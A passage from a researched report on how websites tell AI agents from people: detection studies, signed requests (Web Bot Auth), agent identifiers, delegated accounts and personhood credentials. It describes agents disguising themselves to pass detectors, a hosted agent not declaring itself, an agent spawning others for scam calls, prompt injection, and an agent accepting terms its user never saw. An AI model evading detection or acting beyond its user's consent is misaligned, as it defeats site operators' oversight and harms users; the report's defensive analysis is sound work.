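The two findings are consistent because a researcher's classifier and a deployed defence are built for different tasks. The classifier picks from a short list of visitors and has been trained on labelled examples of each. A defence on a public website has to handle every kind of visitor, including agents it has no examples of, while letting nearly all real customers through, so its makers tolerate many oddities. Many defences were also designed when bots were simple scripts, and an agent that operates a real browser looks more like a person than like a script.

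Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues tested this last explanation in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026). They trained detectors to sort visits into "human" and "bot", then ran them on sessions by a real AI agent. Three of the four types of detector classified 30–39% of these sessions as human. When they added "agent" as a third category, the detectors missed no agent sessions in any of 30 runs.

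Choudhary and colleagues conclude that the fault lies in having only two categories. That seems slightly too strong, because the fourth detector caught every agent with just two, although they think this was a coincidence. Adding a category also gives a detector examples of agents to learn from, which may matter as much as the label. Their perfect score also deserves some caution, because the detectors may have learned partly to tell different activities apart. The human sessions came from a public collection of people solving CAPTCHAs, while the agent, always a version of Claude, filled in forms and read web pages.

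### A comparison by a company that sells detection

*Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, by the company Roundtable, compares five commercial detectors on tasks such as signing up, answering a survey and writing a review. It reports detection rates from 33% to 87%. Roundtable's own product, Proof of Human, came first, and products that look at behaviour did better than those that rely mainly on the device and network.

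Roundtable designed and ran the test, and it sells Proof of Human, the product that scored highest. Each product faced only 150 sessions, ten for each combination of task and bot type, so the top score has a margin of error of about plus or minus five percentage points. The headline rates cover all the bots together, and only a third of the sessions were in the AI agent category. Proof of Human missed about 20 sessions. If those were all AI agents, it caught only 60% of the AI agent sessions, though the real figure may be much higher.

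Roundtable acknowledges other weaknesses in the test. The bots ran in their default configurations, and nobody tried to get them past a particular product. The test also included no people, so it didn't measure how often each product would turn away a real customer, and a detector that flagged every visitor would have come first.

### Agents that a detector has not met

The detectors in these studies scored near-perfectly on the kinds of agents and tasks they were trained on. To test the effect of an unfamiliar task, Wang and colleagues trained FP-Agent on two of its tasks and tested it on the third. F1 fell from above 0.99 to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the task, when the detector used behaviour alone, but stayed between 0.93 and 0.97 when it also used browser traits. A shop could train a detector on its own checkout page, but one trained on another site probably wouldn't work as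 well.

Agents are harder to recognise when the classifier has not been trained on them. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 AI models browse Wikipedia and Amazon through the same control software, and tried to identify each model from its behaviour. For models in the training data, F1 scores ranged from 45% to 96%, compared with about 7% for guessing. They then left one model at a time out of the training data and tested whether the classifier could flag it as unfamiliar. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, most models scored above 0.6, and the highest score was 0.84. The model that was easiest to identify when included in training scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks when left out.

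This experiment compared agents with one another, not with people, and a site may not need to know which model an agent uses. Agents that nobody has studied might still be distinguishable from people. But the studies that include people mostly test agents their classifiers have already seen, so they provide little evidence about whether classifiers can tell unfamiliar agents from people.

How long detection keeps working depends on where the difference between agents and people comes from. Roundtable's claim that the difference will grow assumes that it comes from the way models think. Choudhary and colleagues found instead that their detectors picked up the way automation software operates a browser, and they saw no need to explain the results by the agent's reasoning. Their detectors caught every agent session at all five levels of increasingly elaborate disguise, which suggests that the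 signal is fairly robust for now. But developers can rewrite the automation software without changing the model, so the signal could weaken.

Lugoloobi and colleagues provide partial support for both views. All 14 models used the same control software, so the recognisable traces they left came from the models themselves. But a classifier trained on agents using one piece of control software did little better than chance on agents using another. A website can observe a model's distinctive traits only through that software, and nobody has yet shown that those traits separate agents from people once the software changes.

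Fayolle and colleagues saw several agent tools change noticeably within four months, with no sign that the changes were a response to their study. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), a guide for academics who run online studies, says that behaviour is hard for agents to fake consistently, but that newer models had begun to vary theirs. Defenders can adapt too. When Lugoloobi and colleagues altered their agents' behaviour, the classifier performed much worse, but retraining it on the altered sessions restored most of its performance.

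Retraining requires labelled examples, however. A service can collect these from a popular agent by subscribing to it and recording many sessions, but it cannot do this with a modified agent that one person runs at home on an open-weight model. Detection is therefore likely to work best on well-known products, whose makers the service could also contact, and worst on private agents built for abuse.

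### When most visitors are people

If agents are rare, many of the accounts that even a very accurate detector flags can belong to people. Suppose that a service receives 10,000 sign-ups, 200 of them from agents, and that its detector catches 99% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people. It flags 198 agents and 98 of the 9,800 people, so about a third of the flagged accounts belong to people.

If agents make up a share *a* of sign-ups, and the detector catches a share *d* of agents and wrongly flags a share *f* of people, then people make up a share *f*(1 − *a*) / (*f*(1 − *a*) + *da*) of those flagged. This share depends heavily on *a* and *f*. The last two rows below use the 98.8% detection rate and 0.2% false alarm rate that Roundtable advertises for its product in *Invisible, continuous verification*.

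| Agents per 10,000 sign-ups | Agents caught | People wrongly flagged | Flagged agents | Flagged people | People among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 99% | 1% | 1,980 | 80 | 4% |
| 200 | 99% | 1% | 198 | 98 | 33% |
| 20 | 99% | 1% | 20 | 100 | 83% |
| 200 | 98.8% | 0.2% | 198 | 20 | 9% |
| 20 | 98.8% | 0.2% | 20 | 20 | 50% |

Few services know which row applies to them. Agent traffic grew quickly in 2025 but remained a tiny percentage of the total, according to data from the security firm Human Security in *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*. The share has probably risen since, and it may be different among sign-ups. It is hard to measure because detection systems count only traffic from agents that identify themselves or match a known signature (Fortune, 2026). A service that estimates the number of agents from its detector's results will therefore leave out any the detector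 fails to recognise.

The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because the academic studies include so few people. FP-Agent's test data held roughly 109 human sessions. Even if those sessions were independent, a detector that flagged none of them could still have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 3%. At that rate, the service in the example would flag about 270 people, more than the number of agents it caught. The honeysite study provides even weaker evidence, since its human visits came from two of the researchers' own computers. Neither study shows how a detector would treat elderly customers or people who use assistive software.

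A flag is therefore reasonable grounds for another check, but poor grounds for closing an account. Cloudflare finds that sessions often pass from a person to an agent and back, so even a correct flag may apply to only part of a visit. Its *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* advises site owners to consider what the visitor is trying to do, so that they don't block customers they want. A service also can't tell from a fingerprint whose agent it has found, because everyone who uses the same product leaves much the same fingerprint.

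## Agent identifiers and signed requests

If honest agents identified themselves, services would have less need to guess from typing and scrolling which users are agents. A shop could admit the agents it recognises, complain to the right company when one misbehaves, and concentrate its detection on everything else. If nearly all honest agents identified themselves, an agent that didn't would also stand out. Supporters want to spare services the choice between blocking all agents and letting them all in, though they don't expect spammers to cooperate.

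*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out an early and detailed version of the idea. One of its analogies is the aircraft tail number, which lets an inspector look up the incident and maintenance history of a particular Boeing 747.

### What an identifier would attach to

An identifier could refer to a whole AI system such as ChatGPT, to one running copy of it, or to the user it works for. Chan and colleagues choose the running copy, which they call an instance. For a chatbot, an instance is roughly one chat session, with one user and one history. Two instances of the same system can behave very differently if a user gives one of them harmful instructions or an attacker hijacks it. A service that could identify only the system would have to block every ChatGPT user to stop one. If it could identify only the user, it couldn't tell which of a person's five agents was posting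 spam.

The identifier would be a string of characters, with one part for the system and another for the instance. Chan and colleagues would attach further information to it, starting with the system card (the developer's published description of the system), a record of incidents involving the system, and the identifiers of any agents that started this one or that it has started. They would add the user's identity only where the stakes are high, such as when a company's agent works with critical infrastructure, and perhaps let only the authorities see it.

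The links between agents matter when one agent gives work to others. In one scenario from Chan and colleagues, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and it starts several more agents, possibly at different AI companies, to do the calling. The phone company stores each caller's identifier with the record of the call, and investigators follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could trace network addresses instead, so identifiers might only save time here. Users could also break the links by copying the text of one session into a new one.

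*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an agent's identifier from two kinds of information it might carry. Identity binding links the agent to a person or company that the law can hold responsible, though the name need not be public. Certification means somebody vouches for a property of the agent, such as which tools it can use or how much it may do without human approval.

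Identifiers don't help if anyone can copy them. An attacker might alter one on its way to the service, forge one in another company's name, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Chan and colleagues think existing cryptography could prevent all three attacks, but a genuine identifier can still carry wrong information. By April 2024, for instance, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's system card.

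### Why operators would use them

An operator gains little by identifying its agents unless services treat identified agents better. Chan and colleagues suggest that services could slow down agents without identifiers, or let agents with identifiers skip CAPTCHAs. Governments could require banks to ask for an identifier before an agent moves a large sum. They cite HTTPS, which encrypts web connections, as a precedent. No central body enforced it, but browsers warned people about sites without it, and search engines and other organisations pushed for it until it became normal.

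The 2025 paper also proposes agent channels, which are separate entrances for agents with simpler pages and higher limits. Chan and colleagues warned that there might be little time to introduce them, because agents then had trouble with pages designed for people and would have less reason to use a separate entrance once they improved. Agents can now largely handle such pages, as their success in the French honeysite study suggests.

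Identifying itself can get an agent blocked. Manus was the only agent that Cloudflare's free controls fully blocked in the FP-Agent test, probably because it identified itself. Operators have less reason to identify their agents if doing so gets them blocked. In 2024, Chan and colleagues recommended limited trials of identifiers, mainly for agents that make payments or contact people, and wanted services to keep admitting agents without identifiers.

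### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth is a narrower scheme that lets a website establish which service sent a request "rather than taking the sender's word for it" (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*). Some companies already use it, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a standard version.

The older methods of identifying agents are weak. A program can include its name in each request, but anyone can copy the name. An operator can publish its network addresses, but many agents run on rented servers whose addresses belong to a cloud company. An operator could also agree on a secret password with each website, which is feasible for a few partners but not for the whole web.

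Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the current design. When an agent visits a shop's website, it works like this:

1. The operator has already created a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory, normally at a standard address on its own domain.
2. The agent uses the private key to sign parts of its request. These include the shop's domain name or the full address of the page, and the address of the operator's directory. The signed information also gives the time of signing, an expiry time and the key used.
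3. The shop, or a company that handles its traffic, fetches the public key from the directory unless it already has a copy. It uses the key to check the signature, which fails if anyone has changed a signed part of the request.
4. The shop checks that the signature has not expired. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours.

The shop can then admit, limit or block all requests signed with keys listed at that directory address. If it can't reach the directory, it should treat the request as unverified, not as a forgery, because the operator's server may be down.

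The expiry time matters because a signature may cover only the shop's domain name, and anyone who intercepts such a signature can reuse it for other requests to the same shop until it expires. Operators can reduce this risk by signing the page's address as well. The basic signature also leaves out the body of the request, where a sign-up form normally puts the applicant's name and email address. An agent can sign a digest, a short code computed from the body, but Meunier and Major don't require one because most automated requests only fetch pages.

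Stolen keys are another weakness. An operator can remove a stolen key from its directory but cannot alert the services that use the directory. Those services may keep accepting the key until their stored copies of the directory expire, which takes a day with the settings in Meunier and Major's example.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that the request was signed with the private key matching a public key published at a particular address. If the service knows that the address belongs to OpenAI, it can conclude that OpenAI's platform sent the request, assuming nobody has stolen the key or reused the signature. The signature doesn't show who the user is, what the user asked for or whether the purpose is honest. If a customer booking a table and a tout opening thirty accounts both used the same hosted agent, their requests would carry the same operator's signature.

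Web Bot Auth provides much less than Chan and colleagues proposed. It identifies the platform but not the agent instance, and a basic signature doesn't include the instance's incident history or a link to the agent that started it. Meunier and Major also advise against giving individual people their own keys, because websites could use the keys to track them. To identify the customer behind a shared agent, a site needs another mechanism, such as the hashed user ID that Rijo describes, which lets the site act against one account at a time.

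Chains of agents also remain difficult. Meunier and Major give the example of an agent that works for a user called Alice and fetches a shop's page through another company's remote browser. The agent and the browser can both sign the request. The shop has evidence that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

The scheme also doesn't prevent Sybil attacks. An operator with a bad record can abandon its address and start again at a new one, and Meunier and Major don't try to stop this. Signing mainly helps an honest operator build a record it would not want to lose. Services benefit from that only if they treat unknown addresses more cautiously than familiar ones, which puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

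### When silence is informative

Meunier and Major argue that a missing signature should not count against a visitor. They write that a service that receives an unsigned request "has learned nothing about the sender". This claim is nearly right today, because people's browsers don't sign requests and many legitimate programs don't either. It would be less true of agents if signing became common.

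Suppose that, of 1,000 visits to a site, 900 come from people, 90 from honest agents and 10 from abusive agents, which never sign their requests. These invented figures show how useful a missing signature would be for detecting abusive agents as more honest agents signed.

| Honest agents that sign | Abusive share of unsigned agents | Abusive share of all unsigned visits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1.0% |
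| 50% | 18% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 53% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 92% | 1.1% |

A missing signature could become strong evidence against a visitor that the site already knows is an agent, but it would remain almost worthless as evidence about an unknown visitor. Signing can't replace detection, but it would make detection more useful, because a site could use the request mechanism in the draft to ask an unsigned agent to identify itself.

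A website can't treat every unsigned request as suspect the way a browser warns about every website without an HTTPS certificate. Any honest website can get a certificate, but most honest visitors to a website are people with nothing to sign with. Abusive requests can also be signed, because a spammer who subscribes to a hosted agent gets the operator's signature with it. The site then has to rely on the operator to deal with the spammer.

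### Cloudflare's list and the companies that sign

A signature links a request to an address, but somebody still has to decide whether to trust that address, and few small sites will want to make that decision themselves. Lee describes Cloudflare's list of "signed agents", introduced in August 2025. To qualify, an agent must generally act for end users rather than a single company, its platform must sign requests through Web Bot Auth, and it must follow Cloudflare's policy. Operators apply through a form. Cloudflare publishes the list with data on each agent's traffic, and Lee promised large customers a way to apply one security rule to all signed agents.

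The first four entries were OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, Goose from the payments company Block, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. The last two provide remote browsers for software that other people build, so a signature from either may identify the browser company without showing whose agent is using the browser or for which customer.

Goose is open-source software designed to run on the user's own machine, so its inclusion suggests that agents outside data centres can sign requests too. But anyone who downloads the software could extract a private key shipped inside it, so a locally run agent needs either its own key or a separate service that signs for it.

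According to *web-bot-auth*, an explainer on a personal website, Google is experimenting with signatures for its Google-Agent, and Amazon's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel can check them. The explainer is a weak source for Google's plans, though Lee confirms that OpenAI is participating. A list of companies doesn't show what share of agents identify themselves.

Cloudflare has continued to expand its system. Its *BotBase for Operators* (2026) describes a page where operators can track their applications and declare how their bots use content. In November 2026 the company added controls that let site owners manage access by personal agents (*See the agents, set the terms*, 2026).

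Declarations and signatures identify a bot but don't show how it will behave. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) acknowledges that identity alone "doesn't guarantee a bot will behave responsibly". The company now keeps checking whether its verified bots, an older category than signed agents, obey each site's robots.txt, a file that tells bots which pages to avoid. It also checks whether they respond properly when a site tells them they are sending too many requests. These are sensible tests for crawlers, but neither would catch an agent that slowly opened thirty accounts.

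### The IETF standard and NIST's work

Web Bot Auth is not yet a formal standard. The IETF approved a charter for a working group on 23 October 2025. According to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, the group was due to submit its main specifications for approval by April 2026 and its operational guidance by August. The charter covers AI agents that act for users, but leaves out authenticating those users and assigning reputations to bots.

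The timetable soon slipped. At a meeting in Montréal in November 2025, several participants asked the group to define the problem before choosing a solution, and the chairs dropped the detailed presentations. Use cases were again on the agenda for the group's first interim meeting of 2026 (IETF, 2026).

The first version of the signing protocol to carry the working group's name appeared on 1 September 2026. Meunier and Major intend it to become a standard, but the IETF's steering group, which must approve it, had not begun its review by then. The main specification was therefore at least four months late. In November, Rijo reported that a new coalition of unnamed members was taking agent identity to the IETF.

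NIST is also working on agent identity, though mainly for agents inside organisations. In February 2026 it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which includes research on how agents prove their identity, according to the consultancy IDMWORKS. In a concept paper published that month, NIST also asked how organisations should identify and control agents that can access their systems (Biometric Update, *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*). *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper drew over 600 formal responses.

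NIST has since begun a series of articles on the subject. In *Back to the Future*, Fisher (2026) argued for a strong identity foundation for agents, and in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, Booth (2026) discussed how to design systems to manage those identities. This work may help less with public sign-ups, because a website with a public sign-up form has to deal with agents from strangers, whereas an employer that lets an agent into its payroll system can find out who runs it and issue it with an account.

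### Who decides which agents to trust

Many of the objections in Montréal were about who would gain from signed requests. According to minutes from the IETF (2025), Daniel Gillmor argued that bots and websites might keep trying to outwit each other anyway, in which case the total effect would be a "fast lane for well-resourced providers". Alissa Cooper expected commercial companies to manage well enough and was more concerned about well-intentioned independent groups with little money.

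Gillmor's example was a bot run by Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, to check what prices a shop offers to anonymous customers. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can block it or show it different prices. Samuel Schlesinger found this example very compelling.

Mark Nottingham of Cloudflare, who presented the original case for the work, acknowledged that reputations build up over time and could concentrate bot traffic in fewer hands. This could happen without anyone intending it, because services have a reason to restrict a new agent that has no record, and those restrictions make it harder for the agent to earn one.

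Cloudflare's several roles add to this concern. It helps write the standard, checks signatures for the sites it protects and decides which agents to list. It also sells a remote browser, Browser Rendering, which it has put on the list. A competitor whose application failed would have grounds to suspect unfair treatment, though these roles aren't evidence of it.

Gatekeepers can also do their job badly. Chan and colleagues (2025) describe TRUSTe, later TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies but often made none of the checks it claimed to make. Research they cite from 2009 found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without it.

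Defenders of signed requests can reply that nobody needs Cloudflare's permission to sign. Any operator with a web domain can publish a key, and any service can check it without a prior agreement. *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), an IETF draft, proposes a common format for operators to state who they are, what their agent is for and how many requests to expect. Several organisations could then publish lists of operators, and each service could choose which lists to follow. A library association, for example, could vouch for web-archiving tools that Cloudflare had left out.

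People who run their own agents would need help getting identifiers. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, which automated the process of getting HTTPS certificates for websites, as a model for a service that could issue these identifiers.

This reply is good on the protocol but weaker on what websites will do. A site that pays a company to manage its bot traffic will probably use that company's list, however many others exist. At the Montréal meeting, John Levine compared the problem to email spam and noted that email reputation is still imperfect after three decades.

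More registries also wouldn't help the Consumer Reports bot, which needs to go unrecognised. It depends on sites admitting visitors who don't identify themselves, so it could lose access if sites treated anonymity as a sign of bad intent. Eric Rescorla, who defended anonymous browsing in Montréal, has since proposed an alternative with Richard Barnes. Their *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026) would let sites separate wanted from unwanted traffic and apply rate limits without tying each request to a particular sender. The working group scheduled 40 minutes for this proposal in July, the same as for signed requests (IETF, 2026).

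## Accounts opened by an agent for a known person

A signed request identifies the company whose platform an agent runs on, but the service may care more about who the customer is. Supporters of accounts tied to a known person argue that a service need not keep agents out if every account can be traced to someone who answers for it. Similarly, a shopkeeper doesn't usually mind whether customers come in person or send an assistant, as long as someone is responsible for the bill and can be contacted if it goes unpaid.

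A service that knows who is responsible for an account can bill, warn or ban that person even if an agent did the clicking, so failing to notice an agent does less harm. Honest customers also don't get turned away because their visits look automated. Services have a commercial reason to welcome agents too. Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque warn in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents* that an agent working unsupervised gets stuck at a sign-up process built for people and "may choose to deploy elsewhere". Much of the technology already exists, since people routinely let a calendar app read their flight bookings without giving it their airline password.

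### The Cloudflare and Stripe protocol

The best working example is a protocol that Cloudflare designed with the payments company Stripe and launched on 30 April 2026. It is for people who ask an agent to write software and then want the result online. That requires an account with a hosting company, a way to pay and an access key, and people used to arrange all three by hand. Cloudflare (2026) describes the new process roughly as follows:

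1. The user signs in to Stripe through a command-line tool and asks the agent to build something and publish it at a new domain name.
2. The agent requests a catalogue of services, which providers such as Cloudflare publish in a form that software can read. It picks what the task needs, so the user doesn't have to know who sells domain names.
3. Stripe vouches for the signed-in user. If Cloudflare has no account under that user's email address, it opens one and returns an access key, which the Stripe tool stores for the agent to use.
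4. When the agent buys something, Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token, which lets Cloudflare bill the customer without the agent ever seeing a card number. By default, Stripe lets the agent spend at most $100 a month with any one provider.

The person still has to agree at several points. They must sign in to Stripe and accept Cloudflare's terms of service. If they already have a Cloudflare account, they must also grant access to it. This is sensible because that account may contain years of other work. If their Stripe account has no payment method, the agent asks them to add one.

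The spending cap protects the user from a careless agent, though an agent that uses five providers could still spend $500 a month. It protects other people much less, because a domain name for a fake bank costs about the same as one for a real business. Cloudflare protects the public by knowing which account to close and which company vouched for its owner.

The protocol is better at linking an account to a person than at showing who did what with it. Cloudflare describes how Stripe vouches for the user, but does not describe a separate identity for the agent. If a customer disputed a purchase, the link to Stripe would show whose account it was, but might not show whether the customer or the agent decided to buy.

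### Temporary accounts

The April protocol starts with a person signing in, so it doesn't help an agent working alone overnight. On 19 June 2026, Cloudflare therefore introduced a way for agents to publish programs before anyone has signed up (Cloudflare, *Temporary accounts for AI agent deployments*, 2026). When an agent tries to publish without logging in, Cloudflare's command-line tool displays the temporary option. If the agent accepts, Cloudflare opens an account and supplies an access key and a claim link.

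The agent can revise and republish its program for 60 minutes. During that time the user can follow the link, sign in or sign up, and keep the account with everything in it. If nobody claims the account, Cloudflare deletes it.

Until then, the account isn't linked to a known person, so Cloudflare limits what it can do. The feature's documentation, *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)*, lists limits that include one database of up to 100 MB and up to 1,000 static files. Cloudflare also restricts how often anyone can create these accounts, and may refuse requests that fail further checks for abuse.

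Cloudflare also requires a proof of work, a calculation that takes a computer some effort, before it opens an account. The example in the documentation takes 16 million steps, each needing the result of the one before. Like the direct tests Douceur analysed, the proof of work doesn't cap how many accounts one party can open, so the limits on creation and size matter more.

The person's agreement is also weaker here. Companies that build the feature into their own products must get the user to accept Cloudflare's terms before they create an account. But when an agent uses the command-line tool directly, the tool only prints a notice that continuing means accepting the terms. The documentation's sample prompt includes an instruction not to ask questions, so an agent that follows it would accept a contract its user may never have seen.

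A claim doesn't fully solve the attribution problem either. Anyone with the link can claim the account, so a claim shows who took it over but not who told the agent to publish the program. An unclaimed account has no known owner.

These accounts still seem reasonable for short experiments. Simon Willison, a software developer, had an agent build and publish a small tool for following web redirects, and found that the feature worked as advertised and was interesting for people as well as agents (Willison, 2026, *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*). Cloudflare is similarly relaxed about payment. In August it announced wallets that let agents pay for what they access, with identity optional (Manic, 2026, *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*).

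### Delegation: who is acting, for whom and within what limits

The simplest way to let an agent use an existing account is to give it the password. The agent can then do everything its user can, without the service detecting the change. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor whose agent logs in to a medical portal. The portal treats the agent as the doctor and includes a specialist's video assessment in the records. The agent can only read text, so it suggests a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard warning that it didn't use all the information, which the doctor overlooks.

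South and colleagues want the service to be able to verify that the visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular user, and that this user has permitted the action. They would extend two established systems, OAuth 2.0, which lets one program use part of an account at another service, and OpenID Connect, which lets people sign in to a website through a company such as Google. The agent would carry three signed digital records, called tokens:

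- The user's ID token contains information about the user from the identity provider, the company with which the user signs in.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and may describe its abilities and limitations.
- The delegation token, which the user signs, states what the agent may do and until when. It refers to the other two tokens, so a service can check that this user gave this permission to this agent.

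In the medical example, the portal could have detected that the agent could not process video and prompted a person to review that part of the record.

People who run agents on their own machines, rather than using one from a large company, could also use this approach, as long as a service accepts the company that vouches for them.

People find it easiest to describe an agent's permissions in ordinary language, but terms such as "sensitive data" are ambiguous, and an attacker may be able to trick a model into ignoring an instruction. South and colleagues therefore suggest that an AI model translate the user's wishes into exact rules about files, accounts and other resources, which the user then approves. For example, the rules might let an agent edit the folders for one project but keep it out of the financial folders. Ordinary software would enforce the rules, so they would still hold if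 someone tricked the agent.

This seems right for access to files, since a rule can easily block a folder. It is less convincing for open-ended tasks, because it is hard to write a rule for "book a hotel I would like". The translation may also contain mistakes that the user misses, especially if the rules are long. People who see too many requests for approval start granting them without reading. South and colleagues left it to later work to test how reliably models translate such instructions.

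A user would withdraw permission by revoking the token or letting it expire, and services that check the token's status should then refuse the agent. Revocation is harder when agents pass work to other agents. Suppose a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for figures and lets it read two columns of a database. If the user then cancels the first agent's permission, the second agent's should end too. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents*, a July 2026 draft proposal for an internet standard, notes that no existing standard can cancel a permission and all those derived from it in under a second. It also finds no standard way to record which agent used whose credential, for what purpose and on whose authority.

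The IETF's OAuth group added agents acting for users to its remit in June 2026. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that the subject came up in several sessions at the IETF's recent meeting in San Francisco, and that much of the discussion concerned problems the standards community had worked on for decades.

Some companies already use delegation internally. The payments company Block built a system that lets each of its services take into account the user, the software acting for that user, the limits of that software's authority and the particular request (Block's *Who's Asking?*). Agreement is much easier in this case than between a website and a stranger's agent, because Block controls the services involved.

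### When the person has to answer for the agent

Knowing the person behind an agent is most useful if the law holds that person responsible. Under the law of agency, which covers people who act for others, someone can be bound by an act they never authorised if an outsider reasonably believed they had. South and colleagues argue that verifiable delegation would reduce the need to rely on appearances, because a service could check what the person had actually authorised.

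They acknowledge that it is uncertain how these rules will apply to AI agents. They cite a case that Air Canada lost after arguing that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The case supports the general idea that whoever deploys software is responsible for it. But the chatbot belonged to the airline, so the case doesn't settle what happens when a customer's own agent misreads an instruction.

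### Acting against one user of a shared agent

Delegation requires services, identity providers and agents to adopt new tokens. In November 2026, Cloudflare proposed principles for agents that run on their operator's servers, such as Muse and Dots, and offered some tools that sites could use immediately. Its position paper lists 14 problems that these agents cause for websites, from disputed purchases to adverts that nobody sees because an agent reads the article.

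The paper's central rule, the Intermediation Principle, is that an agent between a user and a site shouldn't change the business relationship between them or anyone's responsibility for security. In the words Rijo quotes, sites should be able to "recognize, serve, and hold accountable" a user who comes through an agent, as they could if the user visited directly. The agent and its operator should also be accountable, because an agent can do things that no person could.

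The paper also sets out a four-level scale of user identity. A scale is useful because services need different amounts of information. A newspaper may only need to distinguish one reader from another, while a bank needs a legal name.

One of the tools is Cloudflare's Hashed User ID, which hashes a person's username into a code when they log in to a site that uses it. The same username always produces the same code on that site but a different one on other sites, and Cloudflare doesn't store the username itself. The site can then see what each user has been doing and block individual users.

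If 5,000 people use the same hosted agent on a ticket site and one of them abuses it, the site can block the code for that person's username without affecting the other 4,999.

In *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection*, Lee argues for this focus on accounts because attackers can easily change network addresses, but creating believable new accounts takes more work. In one example, someone uses the same account from New York, London and San Francisco within five minutes. The site then needs to know whether the activity is authentic, which is a different question from whether it is automated. Cloudflare's *Follow the thread* (2026) describes a dashboard the company added in October for following such patterns over time.

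A website can already suspend an abusive account without the Hashed User ID, which mainly makes it easier to connect the account with network evidence and to block its requests before they reach the site. The feature has to be switched on, and Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection (Early Access)* limits it to large customers that pay for bot management.

The tool can't help with visitors who haven't logged in. It also identifies accounts rather than people, so a tout with thirty usernames has thirty codes. At sign-up, Cloudflare can flag email addresses that are throwaway or look randomly generated, but neither check shows that two accounts belong to the same person.

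### What a vouch is worth

When Stripe vouches for a user, Cloudflare relies on Stripe's checks. Cloudflare allows for a Stripe user who hasn't yet added a payment method, so Stripe may initially have little more to go on than an email address and a successful login. A payment method adds evidence, but that evidence comes from the bank rather than from Stripe.

The arrangement could become weaker as more platforms join. Cloudflare invites any platform with signed-in users to play Stripe's role, and its announcement doesn't set a minimum standard for how those platforms check their users. A service that lets ten platforms vouch for users is only as selective as the least careful of the ten. If that platform lets one person open twenty accounts, the service may receive what look like twenty separate customers.

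Cloudflare could refuse to work with platforms that send it many abusive customers, which gives platforms a reason to check the users they vouch for. But Cloudflare also wants new customers and says it wants sign-up to involve "zero friction", so it has a reason not to demand too much of platforms. Data on how often accounts opened through different platforms turn out to be abusive would help show which incentive is stronger.

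Even a careful check at sign-up may later point to the wrong person, because if a thief uses a stolen account to start an agent, the records lead to the victim. Lee reports that 41% of logins across Cloudflare's network used credentials that had appeared in a data leak. Many presumably came from rightful owners who had reused an old password, so the figure isn't a rate of theft.

### Limits that apply whoever is acting

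All these arrangements work poorly when an agent looks like an ordinary customer. When an agent uses its user's browser and existing login, the service may receive no delegation token and have no reason to ask for one. Some hosted agents also do not identify themselves. In *Does Meta’s Muse AI Agent try to pretend it’s human?*, Loosemore (2026) describes asking a friend to have Muse look up bin collection dates on a website Loosemore had built. Muse used the ordinary pages, although an interface for software was available, and did not declare that it was an agent.

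Loosemore's August 2026 briefing, *Know Your Agent*, recommends that services check whatever evidence an agent provides and also limit consequential actions, regardless of who takes them.

When an agent declares itself, the service would check the operator's signature and whether the user's permission is still valid and covers this exact action. It would then apply its own limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh request for confirmation before anything unusual or irreversible. If the request passes, the service would carry it out and send the user a receipt, so they can see what happened and challenge it. If it fails, the service would refuse and give a reason.

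A service's own limits still apply to an undeclared agent that skips the checks on signatures and permission, and to a hijacked agent with valid permission. These limits are the most useful measure in this briefing because they don't depend on recognising agents. For example, a phone company that lets customers reverse a cancellation for a few days protects them whether an agent wrongly cancelled the service or they pressed the wrong button themselves.

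A request for confirmation only helps if it reaches the person, and an agent with access to its user's email and text messages could answer it. Delays and confirmations also inconvenience customers who aren't using agents. Loosemore points to early payment schemes as evidence that signed instructions, restricted means of payment and proper records can work together, but doesn't know whether the approach will work for benefits, health or housing. A missed deadline for a benefit claim may be much harder to put right than a mistaken order, which a shop can refund.

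Limits on each account also do little against someone with many accounts, since a $100 cap on each of thirty accounts still allows $3,000 in total.

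## Personhood credentials: proving there is one person behind an account

A $100 spending cap per account would work again if a service could limit each person to one account. The service could enforce that limit by checking everyone's passport, but then a gardening forum would have every member's legal name. Personhood credentials are an attempt to limit people to one account without giving the service their names. Each credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person who hasn't already received one from the same issuer, the body that checks applicants and grants credentials.

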